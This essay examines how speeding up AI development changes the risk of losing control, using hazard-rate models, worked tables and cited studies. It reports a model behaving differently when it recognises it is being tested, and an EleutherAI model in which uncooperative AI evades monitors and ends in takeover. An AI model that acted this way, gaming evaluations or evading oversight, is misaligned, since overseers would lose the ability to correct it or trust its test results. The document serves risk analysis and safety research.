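In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, also called transition risks. A state risk builds up as long as people remain in some condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth in the next thousand years than in the next ten. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and people face it once, however long they wait beforehand.

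AI poses both kinds of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, counts running an existing model as a state risk, because each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model with unknown properties is a step risk. A company that spreads the same progress over more months adds state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged.

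A step may also become more dangerous when people hurry it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, allow for this with an exponent, ζ. At any given level of technology, the hazard rate is proportional to the pace raised to the power ζ, and the time spent there is proportional to 1/pace. The risk of passing through that level is therefore proportional to

pace^(ζ − 1)

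The table applies this to three years' worth of progress at twice the normal pace.

| ζ | What it means | Probability of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only time spent at each level matters | 2.5% |
| 1 | Each step carries a fixed risk at any speed | 4.9% |
| 2 | Each step is twice as risky at twice the speed | 9.6% |

The middle row describes a case like Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster does not change the risk of each pull. For AI research, ζ would be above 1 if the same staff had to examine two new models at once instead of learning from the first before the second arrived. Much of the disagreement about ζ is therefore about whether protective work can keep up with faster progress.

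### When acceleration lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study existential risk, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. This outcome is narrower than Bounded and Strict loss of control. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology and is never zero. If the rate does not eventually fall towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster cannot make one more likely in the long run. If it falls far enough for survival to be possible, going faster shortens the dangerous period. Stopping permanently is the worst choice in this model because the hazard then continues forever.

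The benefit of faster progress can be small. In one simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A ten-year leap forward in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The result holds only if something makes the hazard fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so risk first rises with technology and then declines. In their model, this makes long-term survival possible only if extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer. They also assume that policy is optimal, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the conclusion.

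For AI, the more doubtful condition is that everything affecting the hazard has to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where it doesn't. Let the hazard rate be A × x, where A is the level of dangerous technology and x falls as safety tools and policies improve:

A = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^(−2)

With k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 13.5%. With k = 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Safety improves at the same rate in both cases, but in the second it improves too slowly to keep up with the technology. Automated AI research could easily produce this imbalance, since it speeds up AI development far more than it speeds up legislation.

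Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They start from the premise that standing still isn't safe once some risky technology exists. This is true in the worked example too, but how much risk a halt adds depends on when it starts. A halt on the first day would hold the hazard rate at 0.5% a year, and it would take about ten years to accumulate as much hazard as three years of normal progress. If the halt came after those three years, the rate would stay at 4% a year and the same amount of hazard would accumulate in about 15 months.

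Slower AI progress can also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the combined risk from other future technologies, such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology, at about 8%, compared with 10% for AI. If superintelligent AI came first and went well, it might help people deal with those dangers. An estimate of loss-of-control risk does not include this benefit, so it is not enough to determine whether slower progress would be better overall.

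### Adding protective work to the worked example

The worked example has had no protective work in it, but the same baseline can be read in a way that includes some. Suppose each year's worth of capability progress multiplies the hazard rate by four, and each year's worth of protective progress halves it. If s is the number of years' worth of normal protective progress since the start, then

hazard rate = 0.005 × 2^(2c − s)

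At the normal pace, c and s both rise by one each year. The hazard rate still doubles annually, and the three-year probability is still 4.9%. The two readings lead to different results only when the pace changes. The table keeps m at 2 and varies the pace of protective work.

| Pace of protective work | Yearly growth in hazard rate | Probability over three years | Probability until three years' worth of capability progress |
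|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8-fold | 70.7% | 5.1% |
| Doubled | 4-fold | 20.3% | 2.5% |
| Tripled | 2-fold | 4.9% | 1.3% |

The multiplier method's 20.3% is in the middle row. If an analyst fits the baseline to a world where people already do safety work and then applies m = 2 to the whole trend, they implicitly assume that protective work also doubles its pace.

Even doubling the pace of protective work is not enough to hold the three-year risk at its baseline. Capability progress has twice the weight of protective progress in this formula, so when capability progress is m times as fast as normal, protective work has to be 2m − 1 times as fast. This is three times as fast when m is 2 and 2.4 times as fast when m is 1.7. If m is 1.7, the three-year risk is 35.5% if protective work stays at its old pace and 13.2% if it also goes 1.7 times as fast.

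The weights are invented, and the baseline doesn't determine them. Capability progress could double the hazard rate 1.5 times a year while protective work removed half a doubling, or the figures could be three doublings and two. Both versions give a 4.9% risk at the normal pace and 20.3% if both kinds of work go twice as fast. But if only capability progress goes twice as fast, the first version gives 40% and the second more than 99%. The risk from protective work failing to keep pace is therefore greater when that work has been offsetting more of the hazard.

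The result changes again when the estimate runs to a fixed level of capability, as the last column of the table shows. Even with protective work at its old pace, doubling the pace of capability progress barely raises the risk, from 4.9% to 5.1%, because the shorter exposure almost makes up for the missing protection. If the estimate instead runs until six years' worth of progress, the risk is 36.5% at the normal pace. At twice the pace, it is 20.3% if protective work also doubles and 70.7% if protective work doesn't speed up at all. Protective work has to go about 1.6 times as fast to keep the risk at 36.5%. Up to a fixed level, then, faster progress adds risk only if protective work falls far enough behind, and a smaller lag is enough when the estimate runs further.

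### Whether AI speeds up protective work equally

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that automation favours capability research over alignment research because capability results are easier to check. Researchers can test whether a program runs, and a model can't fake a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem. It is much harder to score whether a model is honest or uninterested in power. Alignment researchers also have to decide what good behaviour is, including what a system should do when the people it answers to want different things.

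A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity showed signs of this recognition in 29% of test transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. An automated safety researcher could therefore improve a test score without making the model safer.

Checking the research is another bottleneck. By Lermen's estimate, 10,000 AI researchers would produce about a trillion tokens (mostly words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day. They would have to rely on summaries, which other AI systems would probably write. Capability research has this problem too, but a developer can test a faster training method without reading how an agent found it.

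The concern predates automated research. A commenter discussing an early version of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that unsafe AI is easier for many people to work on in parallel than safe AI. If so, a workforce of many AI copies would help safety research less than it would help work on unsafe AI, even if every copy were willing and competent.

None of these arguments measures the difference in speed, though its size matters a great deal. Suppose AI adds half as much to the pace of protective work as to the pace of capability research. At m = 2, protective work would then go 1.5 times as fast as normal, and the three-year probability in the worked example would be 40.5% instead of 20.3%.

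There is good evidence that AI can speed up some protective work. Claude agents beat human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and other agents found training methods that reduced ten known kinds of misbehaviour. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI has made safety researchers much more productive over the past few years. Current models also give researchers something more realistic to study. Protective work with a clear score, such as finding security flaws or training monitors against known failures, could plausibly speed up as much as capability research. Both agent projects had such a score, so they are weak evidence about work that lacks one.

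AI can hardly speed up some protective work. It can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still have to negotiate it, and a regulator still has to hire inspectors. Amdahl's law applies here as it does in a laboratory. If a third of protective work has to be done at human speed, the whole can never go more than three times as fast, which is barely the speedup needed to offset a doubling of capability progress in the worked example. If a quarter has to be done at human speed, the rest must go nine times as fast to achieve that threefold speedup. These limits are too strict where technical safeguards can replace slower institutions, but few safeguards can replace a law that binds every developer.

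### A model of oversight racing capability

*When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, by the AI research group EleutherAI, models this race in more detail. It divides the AI labour that builds new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct AI, and tends to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative labour does the reverse. A fixed amount of human labour matters less as the AI pools grow.

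Three processes determine how large the uncooperative pool becomes:

- *Leakage:* people and cooperative AI accidentally produce some uncooperative behaviour in the next generation. Nothing leaks the other way.
- *Detection and repair:* people and cooperative AI build monitors and fix the problems they find. A known problem continues to do harm until someone fixes it.
- *Evasion:* uncooperative AI develops ways to avoid detection. Oversight also gets harder without any deliberate evasion, because automated systems become larger and more complex.

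In EleutherAI's central estimate, the uncooperative share of AI labour rises from 5% to about 25%. EleutherAI counts anything above 10% as high risk, though it acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Either about three times as much monitoring or fixing known problems about six times as fast would keep the share below 10%. Faster fixes alone could not bring it below about 8%, because people can fix only the problems they have found.

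The forecast is very uncertain. Across the range of inputs EleutherAI considers plausible, 35% of simulated futures end well. The model also assumes that all present misbehaviour is the kind that propagates to successors. EleutherAI says this is not true today but may become closer to true. If only a tenth of present misbehaviour were of this kind, the uncooperative share would end at around 1.5%.

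The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so a faster takeoff takes AI through the same sequence in less calendar time and ends at the same uncooperative share. This result depends on monitoring and repair speeding up along with everything else. If AI labour grows twice as fast while people still take the same number of weeks to fix a known problem, the repair rate in the model's time is halved. EleutherAI finds that when this rate falls below its central value, the model ends in a full takeover by uncooperative AI. It notes that the model leaves out human-pace limits on how quickly AI systems are replaced.

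Speed also affects how useful a warning is. EleutherAI suggests checking whether observed misbehaviour has risen by the time AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. In the simulations, the chance of a good outcome is 35% overall, 60% if misbehaviour is no higher than today, and 29% if it is higher. Among the simulated futures in which the uncooperative share ends above 20%, the fastest quarter pass that level within about five months of this point, assuming AI labour doubles 2.4 times a year. At twice that rate, they would pass it within two and a half months, less than the shortest interval between Anthropic's Risk Reports.

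### Reasons for going faster or slower

Anthropic wrote in its February report that it isn't obvious whether accelerating AI development raises or lowers risk overall. It gave three ways that acceleration could raise it:

- Researchers would have less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous.
- Developers would have fewer chances to test and improve their safeguards before AI becomes very capable.
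- The rest of the world would have less time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it.

In all three cases, protective work falls behind. Faster AI researchers could shorten some studies and tests but would help much less with public adaptation.

Anthropic also gave three ways that acceleration could lower risk. It could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It could make developers more likely to build very advanced AI with methods like today's, which Anthropic thinks tend to avoid the kinds of training most likely to produce dangerous goals. Very capable AI would also arrive while hardware was still relatively scarce, which could limit any further acceleration.

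These reasons concern the conditions in which advanced AI arrives, so changing the pace of protective work in the formula would not capture them. The training argument would lower propensity, and the hardware argument would lower m later on. A democratic lead mainly affects who holds power rather than whether people can control AI, but it could also help with control if the leading developers used it to slow down at the critical time. A company that accelerates to gain a lead but never slows down gets no extra time for protective work.

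Gan estimates how much a developer could reduce the risk of catastrophe by using a one-year lead for safety research. The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's alternative, the developer first uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows the same capability path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so repeating the original research takes an eighth of it instead of half. The developer gives the rest to safety, and customers get nothing until the end. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's central estimate assumes.

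The large benefit depends on lessons from early models continuing to protect people from much stronger ones, which is far from certain. It also depends on how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan calculates that the final model's hazard would have to be about 57 times lower to stay under a ceiling of roughly 1.6% a month for each of three companies. At the assumed productivity, that takes at least 17 months of safety research using all of a developer's computing power, and the developer has 30 months, including the year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no schedule can meet the deadline and keep the hazard under the ceiling.
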